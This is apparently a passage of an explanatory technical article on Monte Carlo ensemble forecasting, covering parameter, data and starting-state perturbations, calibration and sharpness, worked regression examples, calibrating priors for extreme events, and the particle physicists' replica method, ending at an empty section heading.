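# Monte Carlo ensembles from perturbed model parameters: how they are built, how their spread is checked, and what the spread means

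## What is an ensemble of perturbed forecasts?

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts of the same quantity, made by running one model many times with random changes between runs. Each run is a member of the ensemble, and each random change is a perturbation. The forecaster treats the scatter of the members as a probability distribution for the outcome. If 10 of 50 members have frost tomorrow night, the forecast probability of frost is 20%. The procedure is a Monte Carlo method because it relies on repeated random sampling. Weather services run ensembles every day, and climate scientists, particle physicists, insurers and people who forecast AI progress use versions of the procedure.

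The random changes can apply to the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in its equations), the data used to set those parameters, or the model's starting conditions. The main question about any ensemble is whether the scatter of its forecasts matches their actual errors.

### Why one forecast is not enough

A passenger is waiting for a bus that a phone app shows 6 kilometres away. Records of past trips give an average speed of 20 kilometres an hour on this road, so the passenger forecasts a wait of 18 minutes. The model is distance divided by speed, and its one parameter is the speed. This is a plug-in forecast because it treats the best-fit value of the parameter as exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* describes the same practice among users of large scientific models, who adjust the inputs until the output fits the observations and then predict with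 the fitted values.

The calculation gives 18 minutes whether the average speed comes from five past trips or five thousand, and whether the road is empty or half closed for a street market. It does not account for how good its inputs are, so readers cannot tell from the result how large its error might be.

The passenger could look up how wrong past forecasts were and attach that figure to today's. Roulston and Smith (2003), in *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles*, call this "dressing" a single forecast, and they regard any forecast with an estimate of its accuracy as better than a best guess alone. In its simplest form, though, dressing averages over all past occasions, so it gives the same error range every day, while real errors are larger on some days than on others.

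The storm of October 1987 struck southern England after forecasters had failed to predict it. Palmer (2018), who led the team that built the ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), discusses the storm in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*. He explains that the equations of the atmosphere are nonlinear, so how fast a small error grows depends on the state of the atmosphere at the time. Forecasts several days ahead are useful on average, but occasionally a small error in the starting conditions ruins one much sooner.

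In the 1980s the Dutch meteorologist Henk Tennekes argued that every forecast should come with a forecast of its own skill. Palmer thought this was not enough. If people had been told only that the forecast of a fairly calm day might be badly wrong, they would still have had no reason to expect hurricane-force gusts. A reliable ensemble could have shown them the storm as one of the possibilities. For the same reason, he is wary of averaging the members into one forecast, because averaging removes the rare extremes that people most need to hear about.

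*20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues, 2013) shows two ensemble forecasts of the temperature in London, for 26 June 1994 and 26 June 1995. The members stay close together for days in one forecast and spread apart in the other. A single forecast for each date would have been one line on the chart and would not have shown this difference.

### Five sources of error

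An ensemble can represent only those errors that its perturbations imitate, so it helps to separate the ways in which a forecast goes wrong. The bus forecast has all five:

- The starting state. The app may put the bus 300 metres from where it really is.
- The parameter values. The true average speed on this road may be 19 or 22 kilometres an hour, and the records do not settle which. This is parameter uncertainty.
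- Noise in the fitted data. The recorded trips include chance delays, and another month of records would have given a slightly different average.
- Randomness in the future itself. Even a passenger who knew the position and the average speed exactly could not know how many red lights this bus will meet.
- Model error. Suppose the driver always waits four minutes at a stop halfway along, to keep to the timetable. Distance divided by speed has no place for that wait. A lower speed would correct the forecast for a bus that has yet to reach the stop and spoil it for a bus that has already left.

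The second and third items overlap because noise in the data is one cause of parameter uncertainty. They are worth keeping separate because a parameter can be uncertain for other reasons. For example, sometimes there is so little relevant data that an expert has to guess a plausible range.

Other fields classify the sources of uncertainty differently. In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007) also count five sources. One is forcing, which means influences from outside the climate system, chiefly future greenhouse gas emissions. They treat it separately because people can choose their emissions, and forecasters should give them reliable information about each choice. They count the choice between rival formulas for the same process as part of parameter uncertainty, and they call model error "model inadequacy".

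Stainforth and colleagues also divide the starting state into two kinds of quantity. Some change slowly, such as the pattern of temperature and salt in the oceans, and measuring them better today would improve a forecast for decades ahead. Others mix so quickly that better measurements make no difference to a distant forecast, and over such periods they are effectively random. In a 49-member ensemble from a single climate model, whose members had the same parameters and differed only in their starting states, eight-year average winter rainfall over the Mediterranean basin varied across a range of about 17%.

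### What each kind of perturbation represents

The most direct way to represent parameter uncertainty is to draw the parameters once for each member and keep them fixed throughout the forecast. The passenger might draw speeds of 24, 20 and 18 kilometres an hour from a distribution centred near 20, and get waits of 15, 18 and 20 minutes. The spread, the standard deviation of the members around their mean, then reflects only uncertainty about the average speed, because no member includes random delays such as red lights. To cover future randomness, the passenger must also add a random delay to each member. Only the two kinds of draw together give a full predictive distribution, the probability distribution that a forecast assigns to an outcome not yet seen.

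A forecaster can also let the parameters vary during the run. If the passenger draws a new speed for every minute of the trip, fast and slow minutes partly cancel. If the draws are independent and vary as much as before, the spread of an 18-minute forecast shrinks to about a quarter of its earlier value. Drawing repeatedly represents fluctuations during the trip, whereas drawing once per member represents an error in the average speed that lasts the whole trip.

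Weather models need perturbations that vary during the run because they divide the atmosphere into grid boxes and cannot resolve anything smaller than a box, which includes most individual clouds. Modellers use approximate formulas, called parametrizations, for the combined effect of clouds, turbulence and other small processes inside a box. The true effect fluctuates around the formula, and the formula is itself imperfect. Random variation during the run represents some of this randomness and some of the model error. For about 25 years ECMWF added noise in proportion to the total effect of all the formulas. On 12 November 2024, according to Roberts (2025), it switched to a scheme of perturbed parametrizations. In *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*, ECMWF says this scheme represents the uncertainty closer to where the errors arise.

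The third method perturbs the data instead of the parameters. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) gives a version for fitted curves. The statistician fits a curve, then adds randomly chosen residuals, which are the gaps between the data points and the curve, back onto it to make an imitation data set. The model is then refitted to that data set. Each refit is a replica, and many replicas give a scatter of parameter values without the need to specify a distribution for them. The scatter represents noise in the data and the part of parameter uncertainty that this noise causes. A forecaster who also draws parameters around each refit to allow for the same noise counts it twice.

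Perturbing the starting state is the easiest of the four to picture, and its importance depends on the system. If the bus's position is wrong by 300 metres, the forecast is wrong by about a minute, however far away the bus is. In the atmosphere, a small starting error can grow until it dominates the forecast, which is why weather ensembles began with this kind of perturbation.

Model error is the hardest kind of error for an ensemble to represent. Kennedy and O'Hagan define it as the mismatch between the observations and the model that remains even at the best-fitting parameter values, and drawing other values from around the best fit does not remove it. If a model of a bus trip leaves out the wait at a timetable stop, no choice of speed will add it. Palmer makes this objection to perturbed parameters. He had helped to write the formula for the drag that mountains exert on the air through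 waves, which rested on the simplest linear theory of those waves. In his view, changing the numbers in the formula could not represent what the theory left out. He calls the idea "quite preposterous" and expects such ensembles to be too narrow. Climate modellers at the Met Office, the British weather service, perturbed parameters all the same. Their ensembles measure the range of answers that one model allows, which can be wide.

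### Where the method comes from

Meteorologists doubted single forecasts almost as soon as computers could produce them. Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, traces the probabilistic view to the early 1950s and to Eric Eady, the first meteorologist to object that forecasters were ignoring the uncertainty in their starting states. In 1969 Edward Epstein proposed a way to forecast the uncertainty directly. *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (2014) describes his method, which calculates how the mean, variance and covariance of the weather variables change with time, without random draws. The calculation is unmanageable for all but very small models. Du (1997) describes an ensemble of separate runs as a finite approximation to it, and credits Cecil Leith with showing in 1974 that such an ensemble has an advantage over a single run.

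In the first trial at ECMWF, in 1979, Tony Hollingsworth followed Leith and added random noise to the starting state, about as large as the estimated error in that state. The trial failed because the model's smoothing removed the noise before it could grow. A perturbation must therefore be the right size and, like real errors in the starting state, have a pattern that the model will amplify. The Met Office avoided the problem in November 1985 by starting seven monthly forecasts from successive analyses of the real atmosphere, 12 hours apart. Palmer, who worked on it, believes it was the first real-time ensemble of its kind. ECMWF's ensemble began on 24 November 1992 with 33 members, ran three times a week, and used perturbations chosen because they grow quickly. Twenty years later it had 51 members and ran twice a day.

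Statisticians came to random perturbation separately. In its basic form, Efron's bootstrap picks observations at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed, until the new sample is as large as the old one, and then recalculates the result. Doing this many times shows how much the result depends on which observations happened to be in the sample. The method suited newly cheap computing, and Efron put the cost of 1,000 repetitions on a small problem at $4.

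Climate scientists then perturbed parameters in the atmospheric part of a full climate model to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. The United Nations climate panel, the IPCC, describes two of these experiments in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). In 2004, Murphy and colleagues changed 29 parameters one at a time and estimated a 5–95% range of 2.4 to 5.4°C. In 2005, Stainforth and colleagues combined high, middle and low values of six parameters in 2,578 simulations and found sensitivities from 2 to 11°C. Both teams used parameter values that experts thought plausible, and the IPCC notes that the probability ranges drawn from these ensembles leave out errors in the structure of the model.

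### Calibration, sharpness and spread

Suppose the passenger now gives a range of waiting times every morning and expects the bus to arrive within it nine times out of ten. If the bus does so on about 90 of 100 mornings, the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Weather forecasters often call this property reliability. Kennedy and O'Hagan use "calibration" to mean fitting parameters to data, a common usage among people who build computer models.

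If the ranges were only two minutes wide and contained the bus's arrival time on just 40 of the 100 mornings, the forecasts would be under-dispersed, meaning their spread is too small for the errors that occur. A passenger who trusted them would often miss the bus. If the range ran from 5 minutes to an hour and contained the arrival time on all 100 mornings, the forecasts would be over-dispersed. A passenger who trusted these would seldom miss the bus but would often wait much longer than necessary. A single morning reveals very little about calibration, because a calibrated 90% range should still miss one time in ten. Forecasters need a long record to test calibration, and a forecast of a one-time event has no such record.

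Sharpness is how narrow a forecast's range is. Two passengers can both give calibrated forecasts that differ greatly in usefulness. One gives the same range every day, 10 to 35 minutes, based on a year of records. The other looks at the traffic and gives 16 to 20 minutes on a quiet morning and 15 to 30 on a wet one. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone. They advise forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated. Calibration comes first because anyone can make a forecast sharper by leaving out a source of error.

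The first ECMWF ensembles perturbed only the starting state. They were somewhat under-dispersed by day seven outside the tropics and badly under-dispersed by day three within them. Enlarging the starting perturbations enough to correct the spread on day seven would have made the ensemble over-dispersed in the first days of the forecast. Palmer and his colleagues concluded that the missing spread was due to model error that the ensemble did not represent, and they began to vary the model's physics at random during the run.

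## How do randomly drawn parameters give a predictive distribution?

The bus passenger needed two random draws for each member, one for the average speed on the road and one for the day's delays. Statisticians write the same recipe as an integral:

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here y is the future outcome, D is the observed data, and θ (theta) represents the model's parameters. The term p(y | θ) is the distribution of the outcome given parameter values θ, and p(θ | D) is the distribution of those values given the data. The integral therefore averages the forecasts from all possible parameter values, weighting each forecast by how plausible its values are given the data. A plug-in forecaster instead uses p(y | θ) at the single best-fit value.

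### Sampling the integral

For most models nobody can solve this integral on paper, but a computer can sample from it. King, Tomz and Wittenberg (2000), in *Making the Most of Statistical Analyses*, set out the steps for political scientists:

1. Fit the model. Record the best-fit parameter values and their covariance matrix, a table of how uncertain each value is and how the errors in different values go together.
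2. Draw one set of parameter values from a normal distribution with that centre and that covariance matrix.
3. Run the model with the drawn values.
4. Draw one outcome from the model's noise distribution around the result.

Steps 2 to 4 produce one member, and King and colleagues suggest repeating them about 1,000 times. To get a 95% interval, the forecaster sorts the 1,000 outcomes and takes the 25th and the 976th as its endpoints.

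King and colleagues distinguish a predicted value, a single draw from step 4, from an expected value, the average of many such draws for the same parameters. Averaging removes the chance variation and leaves only the uncertainty about the parameters. They recommend predicted values for forecasting an election result or next month's exchange rate, and expected values for questions such as the average effect of one explanatory variable.

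The law of total variance splits the spread of the full ensemble in the same way:

Var(y | D) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

E[Var(y | θ)] is the variance of the outcome noise, averaged over the parameter draws, and Var(E[y | θ]) is the variance of the model's noise-free prediction across those draws. The predictive variance is the sum of these two variances, so their standard deviations can't simply be added.

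### A line through ten points

Suppose a forecaster has ten measurements, taken at times t = 1 to 10, and wants to predict the measurement at t = 15. The true relation is a straight line plus independent normal noise with a known standard deviation of 1. The best-fit line is y = 2 + 0.5t, so the best single forecast is 9.5.

The average time is 5.5, and the squared distances of the ten times from this average add up to 82.5. The standard formula for the variance of the fitted line at t = 15 gives

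1/10 + (15 − 5.5)²/82.5 = 0.1 + 90.25/82.5 = 1.19

The 0.1 comes from uncertainty about the height of the line in the middle of the data. The rest comes from uncertainty about its slope and grows with the square of the distance from the middle. The parameter variance is 0.1 at t = 5.5 and 2.65 at t = 20. The outcome noise adds 1 at every time, so the total variance at t = 15 is 2.19 and the spread is 1.48.

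To build the ensemble, the forecaster draws the height at t = 5.5 from a normal distribution with mean 4.75 and standard deviation 0.32, and the slope from one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.11. One member might have a height of 4.95 and a slope of 0.42, which puts its line at 8.94 when t = 15. Adding a noise draw of +0.60 gives the member a value of 9.54. Another might have a height of 4.60, a slope of 0.61 and a noise draw of −1.20, which gives 9.20. Separate draws work here because the errors in the height at t = 5.5 and in the slope are independent. The errors in the slope and in the intercept at t = 0 are correlated, so drawing them separately would make the ensemble far too wide.

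The table compares three ensembles the forecaster could build from the same fit. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval over many repetitions of the whole exercise with new data.

| What varies between members | Variance | Nominal 90% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise only (plug-in) | 1.00 | 7.9 to 11.1 | about 73% |
| Parameters only | 1.19 | 7.7 to 11.3 | about 78% |
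| Parameters and outcome noise | 2.19 | 7.1 to 11.9 | 90% |

The gap between forecast and outcome has a variance of 2.19 whichever ensemble the forecaster builds, so both partial ensembles are under-dispersed. The parameters-only interval covers the height of the true line at t = 15 in 90% of repetitions, so it is the right interval for King and colleagues' expected value but not for a new measurement.

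With thousands of data points around t = 15, the parameter variance would be close to zero. The plug-in interval's coverage would then rise to nearly 90%, while the parameters-only interval would shrink to almost nothing and miss nearly all outcomes.

### Where the parameter distribution comes from

The example drew the height and slope from a normal distribution, which can be justified in two ways. The first uses the sampling distribution of the fit. If someone took ten new measurements at the same times, the noise would differ and the best-fit line would change slightly. Over many repetitions, the fitted height would scatter around the true height with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the fitted slope around the true slope with a standard deviation of 0.11. The forecaster centres this scatter on the one fit available and draws from it.

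The other is Bayes' rule. The forecaster starts with a prior, a distribution for the parameters before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each parameter value. Rescaling the product gives the posterior distribution p(θ | D). With a flat prior, which gives every height and slope equal weight, the posterior for this line is the same normal distribution as before.

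The two answers differ under another prior. Suppose the forecaster believes the slope is near zero and uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The posterior mean of the slope falls from 0.5 to 0.23, the forecast for t = 15 falls from 9.5 to 6.9, and the total variance falls from 2.19 to 1.59. This forecast is sharper, and it is better if the belief is sound. But if the true slope is 0.5, its nominal 90% interval contains the outcome only about a third of the time.

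King and colleagues rely on the central limit theorem, which makes the normal distribution a good approximation when the sample is large. They consider their method compatible with either justification. When the sample is small or the model is strongly nonlinear, the parameter distribution can be skewed or curved, and a normal distribution fits it badly. Forecasters then sample the posterior by other numerical methods or refit the model to perturbed copies of the data.

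### When the noise level is also unknown

Few forecasters know the noise level in advance. In the example, they would have to estimate it from the gaps between the ten points and the fitted line. They would divide the sum of the squared gaps by 8 instead of 10, because two parameters, the line's height and slope, were fitted to the same points, and then take the square root. The resulting estimate, s, has a standard error of about 25%.

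When the noise level is unknown, it is one more parameter to integrate over. For each member, the forecaster first draws a noise level, then a line whose uncertainty matches that level, then an outcome with that much noise. The few members with a high noise level produce extreme outcomes more often than a single normal distribution would, so the predictive distribution becomes a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Cooley et al., in *Predictive efficiency for simple non-linear models*, give the general result for linear regression, which is a t distribution if the noise variance is unknown and a normal one if it is known. In both cases the variance splits into a part for the noise and a part for the parameters.

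With ten points and a fitted line, the t distribution has 8 degrees of freedom. A 90% interval must extend 1.86 spreads to either side of the forecast, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution, and a 99% interval must extend 3.36 instead of 2.58. A forecaster who draws the height and slope but treats s as exact gets 86% coverage from a nominal 90% interval. Coverage falls to about 65% if the forecaster draws no parameters and uses the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise (which divides by 10), as in a full plug-in forecast.

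### Plug-in against integrated forecasts

Besides coverage, we can compare the two kinds of forecast by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability density of the outcome and the density that the forecast gave it. It is zero when the forecast distribution matches the true one and grows as the forecast gives less density to the outcomes that occur.

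In their review *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, George, Liang and Xu (2012) write that plugging in the estimate was the conventional approach until a 1975 paper by the statistician John Aitchison. He considered a normal outcome with known variance v_y and an unknown mean, estimated with variance v_x. The plug-in forecast is a normal distribution with variance v_y. Integrating over a flat prior gives a normal distribution with the same centre but variance v_x + v_y. Aitchison showed that the integrated forecast has the smaller average divergence whatever the true mean is.

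For a single outcome, the average divergence is v_x/(2v_y) for the plug-in forecast and ½ ln(1 + v_x/v_y) for the integrated one. The integrated forecast always has the smaller divergence because ln(1 + r) is less than r for every positive r. In the straight-line example, v_x is 1.19 and v_y is 1, so the divergences are 0.60 and 0.39. On a geometric average, the integrated forecast gives about 23% more density to the outcome that occurs.

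The gap between plug-in and integrated forecasts depends on how much uncertainty the data leave. For a forecast at t = 5.5, in the middle of the ten points, the two values are nearly equal, at 0.050 and 0.048. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) gives a general version of this result. For a model with p parameters and n data points, the leading term of the divergence is p/2n for both forecasts, and they differ only in smaller terms. Integration matters most when data are few, parameters are many, or the forecast lies far from the data.

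George and colleagues note that the integrated forecast usually lies outside the model's own family. For example, no straight line with a noise variance of 1 gives a forecast with a variance of 2.19. They also report Hirotugu Akaike's 1978 observation that the integrated forecast is better than the forecast from one randomly drawn parameter value, so a single member is a poor substitute for the ensemble it comes from. Komaki proved in 2001 that when a forecaster predicts three or more unknown means at once, a prior that pulls the estimates towards a common point gives a smaller average divergence than a flat prior, whatever the true means are.

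### Priors chosen for calibration

Errors in the width of a forecast matter most in the tails. Take the exponential distribution, which is often used to model waiting times. Suppose ten past values average 1, and a planner wants a level that the next value has a 1% chance of exceeding. The plug-in answer is 4.61. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) includes a short program that repeats this calculation on 100,000 simulated data sets, and new values exceed the plug-in level about 2.3% of the time. The integrated answer is 5.85, and new values exceed it exactly 1% of the time.

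Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, ran similar tests on 12 distributions that climate scientists use for extremes. They generated 5,000 data sets of 50 values from a known distribution, equivalent to 50 years of annual maxima. They fitted the distribution to each set by maximum likelihood, calculated the level that new values should exceed once in 200 years, and used the known distribution to find how often they would exceed it. For the normal distribution, new values would exceed the level 1.48 times as often as intended, so the "200-year" level was really a 135-year level. For the generalised extreme value distribution, a three-parameter family that is standard for annual maxima, they would exceed it 2.24 times as often, which makes it an 89-year level.

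They give the example of a government that runs 1,000 flood defences, each designed to fail with a probability of 1% a year. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 10 fail in an average year. At the rate they found for plug-in 100-year levels from the extreme value distribution, about 17 would fail.

Integrating over the parameters corrects this only if the prior is suitable. *On predictive probability matching priors* (Sweeting, 2008) studies priors that make Bayesian predictive probabilities agree with long-run frequencies up to a small error that shrinks as the data grow. For some models, the agreement can be exact. Exactly one combination of a shift and a stretch turns any normal distribution into any other, and a prior that respects this symmetry is called a right Haar prior. For the normal distribution, it is flat in the mean and proportional to 1/σ in the standard deviation σ.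 Forecasts that use it are calibrated for every true mean and standard deviation, and for a fitted straight line it gives the Student's t forecast of the previous section.

The extreme value distribution has a shape parameter that no shift or stretch can change, so it has no right Haar prior. Jewson and colleagues tried several substitutes, and the best was 1/σ combined with a flat prior on the shape. Its forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated with 100 data points and less so with 25. Jeffreys' prior, a common Bayesian default, did worse than the plug-in forecast in their main test.

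Jewson and colleagues used 122 years of annual maximum temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands to estimate how rare the 2018 heatwave would be in the climate of 2022. The plug-in extreme value fit gave a return period of 90 years, and integrating over the parameters shortened it to 34. Integrated forecasts from normal and logistic distributions, which also fitted the data reasonably well, gave 44 and 52 years.

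The reference charts cover 18 models and show how much plug-in predictions understate the frequency of extremes. With 100 data points, the plug-in 200-year level of an extreme value distribution is about a 130-year level. If all three parameters also depend on a predictor such as global temperature, the model has six parameters and the plug-in 200-year level is about a 70-year level. In one chart with only 10 data points, events with a nominal probability of 1 in 500 happen more than 25 times as often as predicted.

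All these tests drew the data from the same family of distributions that the forecaster then fitted, so they measure parameter uncertainty and contain no model error. Even then, integration may recover only part of the loss. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck (2026), in *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving*, found that integrating over one poorly known parameter in insurance reserving recovered about two of the 6.4 coverage points lost.

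### How many members a quantile needs

An ensemble is a finite sample from the predictive distribution, so any statistic estimated from it has a sampling error. For the mean, this error is the spread divided by the square root of the number of members. Roy, Laprise and Gachon (2016), in *Sampling errors of quantile estimations from finite samples of data*, simulated 15,000 samples of each size from 10 to 8,000 and found that the error of a quantile follows the same rule, multiplied by a constant. For a normal distribution, the constant is 2.10 for the 95th percentile, 3.65 for the 99th and 7.82 for the 99.9th. Quantiles far out in the tail are harder to estimate because few members fall near them. The rule holds only for samples of at least about 55 members for the 99th percentile and 550 for the 99.9th.

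In the straight-line example, the spread is 1.48 and the true 95th percentile is 11.9. An ensemble of 50 members estimates that percentile with a standard error of 0.44. With 1,000 members, the standard error is 0.10. Halving the error takes four times as many members.

In *Asymptotic convergence of sampling uncertainty in a 100,000 member ensemble*, Tempest, Craig and Brehmer found the same square-root rule for the mean, the variance and several quantiles in an idealised model of storm clouds, once the ensemble was large enough. According to LMU Munich, where Tempest and Craig did the work, more extreme quantiles need more members before the rule applies.

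Intervals from small ensembles are also too narrow on average, even when every member comes from the correct distribution. If the outcome behaves like one more draw, it is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 gaps formed by m sorted members, counting the open ranges below the lowest and above the highest. The interval from the j-th to the k-th member therefore contains the outcome with probability (k − j)/(m + 1). For the 25th and 976th of 1,000 members, this is 951/1,001, or 95%. For the 3rd and 48th of 50 members, a natural choice for a 90% interval, it is 45/51, or 88%.

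*PathFM* (2026) reports an effect of about this size for its machine-learning system, which forecasts time series. Going from 32 to 1,024 samples raised the coverage of the system's 80% intervals by 4 percentage points across 100 forecasting tasks. If a forecaster is calibrated and interpolates between sorted members in the usual way, counting the gaps between members gives about 75% coverage with 32 members and just under 80% with 1,024. Most of the gain could therefore come from sampling alone.

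Weather forecasters also need many members to estimate the probability of an extreme event precisely. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) compares a 7,424-member ensemble, which a neural network made practical to run, with ensembles of 58 members. The sampling uncertainty of an extreme forecast was about ten times larger with 58 members, close to the factor of 11 expected from the square-root rule. When the true probability is 50%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 58 members and about 1 point with 7,424. Extra members reduce only sampling error. In the straight-line example, a million members with outcome noise alone would estimate the interval very precisely, but it would still cover only 73% of outcomes.

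The right size also depends on who uses the ensemble. Leutbecher found in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that forecast users could benefit from more than the 50 members ECMWF runs. Scientists testing changes to the model could work faster with fewer than 10, as long as they use "fair" scores, which correct for ensemble size.

Some techniques give more accurate estimates from the same number of members. If the members look normal, the forecaster can estimate the 95th percentile from their mean and spread instead of from the sorted list. This lowers the multiplier from 2.10 to about 1.53 and saves nearly half the members, but it gives the wrong answer if the true distribution is skewed. When the noise distribution is known, the forecaster can skip the noise draw and average the members' whole distributions, which is what the integral describes. *PathFM* divides the normal distribution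 into slices of equal probability, one for each member, and uses the midpoint of every slice in shuffled order. Its random inputs therefore cover the distribution without the clumps and gaps that independent draws leave.

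## What happens when the data are perturbed and the model is refitted?

The ensembles in the previous section were built by drawing parameter values from a known distribution. A forecaster who has no such distribution can instead refit the model to randomly perturbed copies of the data and use the scatter of these refits, called replicas. Particle physicists rely heavily on this method and have worked out in the past few years how its results compare with those of Bayes' rule.

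Their problem is the structure of the proton. A proton contains quarks and gluons, which physicists call partons. Nocera (2026), in *Global analyses of helicity-dependent parton distribution functions*, defines a parton distribution function as the density of partons of one kind that carry a fraction x of the momentum of a fast-moving particle such as a proton. Physicists abbreviate the name to PDF, but it is different from the probability density function that statisticians call a PDF. A parton distribution is an unknown function that physicists estimate from data, with an uncertainty of its own.

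Theorists cannot calculate parton distributions over the whole range of x, so physicists fit them to thousands of collision measurements. In *Determination of proton PDF uncertainties with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Risse, Derakhshanian and colleagues (2026) attribute the largest part of the theoretical uncertainty in predictions for the Large Hadron Collider to these distributions.

### The replica method

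The NNPDF collaboration, a group of physicists who represent parton distributions with a neural network, introduced the replica method in the early 2000s. It has four steps:

1. Take the measured values and their covariance matrix, which gives the size of the measurement errors and how they go together.
2. Draw random noise from a normal distribution with that covariance and add it to the measured values.
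3. Fit the model to this imitation data set by minimising χ² (chi-squared), the sum of squared gaps between data and predictions, weighted by the measurement errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new noise, typically 100 times or more.

To predict a new quantity, a physicist calculates it from every replica. The mean is the prediction, and the standard deviation is its uncertainty.

Each imitation data set contains the real measurement errors plus simulated ones. The real errors are the same in every set, so they shift the whole ensemble away from the truth by an unknown amount without adding to its scatter. The simulated errors follow the same distribution as the real ones, so the scatter they cause shows how large the shift is likely to be.

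Many other groups use the Hessian method. They find the best fit, approximate χ² around it by a quadratic function, and vary the parameters until χ² rises by a chosen amount, called the tolerance. Under textbook conditions, a rise of 1 corresponds to one standard deviation. Real data sets often disagree with each other by more than their stated errors allow, so the groups adjust the tolerance, often in a way that Risse and colleagues call ad hoc. *Hadronization in QCD and Fragmentation Functions* (2026) considers it an advantage of replicas that they need no tolerance and no assumption about how χ² depends on the parameters.

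### Related methods

Efron's bootstrap for fitted curves takes its noise from the residuals. A parametric bootstrap instead draws the noise from a stated distribution and centres the imitation data on the fitted model's predictions. The replica method also draws from a stated distribution, but it centres the imitation data on the measurements. Costantini, Madigan and colleagues (2024), in *A critical study of the Monte Carlo replica method*, regard replicas as a singular case of the parametric bootstrap, in which one observation stands in for the distribution it came from. Statisticians usually study many observations of the same quantity, so their results for the bootstrap do not automatically apply to replicas.

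Randomize-then-optimize is a similar method for reconstructing images and other hidden quantities from indirect measurements. Researchers perturb the data, then solve the same optimisation problem that gives the best estimate. If the prior is normal, they also perturb its mean, as *A Computational Framework and Implementation of Implicit Priors in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2025) explains. When the model is linear and the errors are normal, each solution is an independent draw from the posterior. *3D Uncertainty Quantification for Photoacoustic Tomography* (2026) uses this property in photoacoustic tomography, which makes images from the sound that light pulses set off in tissue. Only one side of the equations changes from draw to draw, so the same solver works for every draw.

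For nonlinear models, the solutions no longer follow the posterior exactly. *Sampling Strategies in Bayesian Inversion* (2024) describes a Metropolis–Hastings step that corrects this by accepting or rejecting each solution at random, with probabilities that make the accepted ones follow the posterior. The physicists' replica method has no such step.

### Linear models

The straight line through ten points shows why replicas work for linear models. Its parameters are the height at t = 5.5 and the slope. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each predicted measurement when each parameter changes by one unit. Here J has ten rows, one for each time t, with the entries 1 and t − 5.5. The model's predictions are Jθ, and the best fit to a data set d is

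θ̂(d) = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀd

If D is the real data and η (eta) the simulated noise, the best fit to the perturbed data is

θ̂(D + η) = θ̂(D) + (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀη

The noise is normal with variance σ² and is multiplied by a fixed matrix, so the replicas follow a normal distribution centred on the original best fit, with covariance σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. In the example, σ is 1 and JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 10 and 82.5, so the standard deviations are 0.32 for the height and 0.11 for the slope, the same as in the previous section.

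With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−‖D − Jθ‖²/2σ²), where ‖D − Jθ‖² is the sum of squared differences between data and predictions. This sum equals a constant plus (θ − θ̂)ᵀJᵀJ(θ − θ̂), so the posterior is normal with centre θ̂ and covariance σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, identical to the distribution of the refitted parameters.

Replicas replace only the parameter draws, so a forecaster predicting a new measurement still has to add outcome noise to each replica's line.

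### Nonlinear models

Costantini (2026), in *Propagating data noise through the fit*, worked out what happens when the predictions T(θ) are a curved function of the parameters. At the best fit, the slope of the sum of squares is zero:

Jᵀ(T(θ) − d) = 0

J now depends on θ, and its value at the best fit matters here. If a little noise changes the data, the best fit has to move until the slope is zero again. To first order in the noise, the new best fit is

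θ̂(D + η) ≈ θ̂(D) + A⁻¹Jᵀη, where A = JᵀJ + Σ rₐHₐ

The sum, called the residual-weighted Hessian, runs over the data points. For data point a, rₐ is the residual (the prediction minus the measurement) and Hₐ is the matrix of second derivatives of the prediction. The sum is zero if the model is linear or fits the data perfectly.

The covariance of the replicas follows from this formula. For the Bayesian posterior with a flat prior, Costantini uses the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution with the same peak as the posterior and the same curvature there. The results are

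replica covariance ≈ σ²A⁻¹JᵀJA⁻¹

Bayesian covariance ≈ σ²A⁻¹

and the replica covariance minus the Bayesian one is −σ²A⁻¹(Σ rₐHₐ)A⁻¹.

The Bayesian width depends on how fast the fit gets worse when the parameter moves and the data stay fixed, while the replica width depends on how far the best fit moves when the data change. The two widths are equal for a linear model. For a single parameter, the replica variance is JᵀJ/A times the Bayesian variance, where A is JᵀJ plus the residual-weighted Hessian. The replicas are therefore narrower than the posterior if that Hessian is positive and wider if it is negative.

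The difference is largest when a strongly curved model fits badly. Even a correct model leaves residuals about as large as the noise, but these are both positive and negative, so they tend to cancel when there are many data points. Both formulas assume that the noise is small and that each perturbed data set has one best fit close to the original.

The same formula applies to a parametric bootstrap, but the simulated data are centred on the model's own predictions, where the residuals are zero, so the covariance reduces to σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. Replicas, the bootstrap and Bayes' rule therefore give three different widths for a nonlinear model that fits imperfectly.

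### A square and a circle

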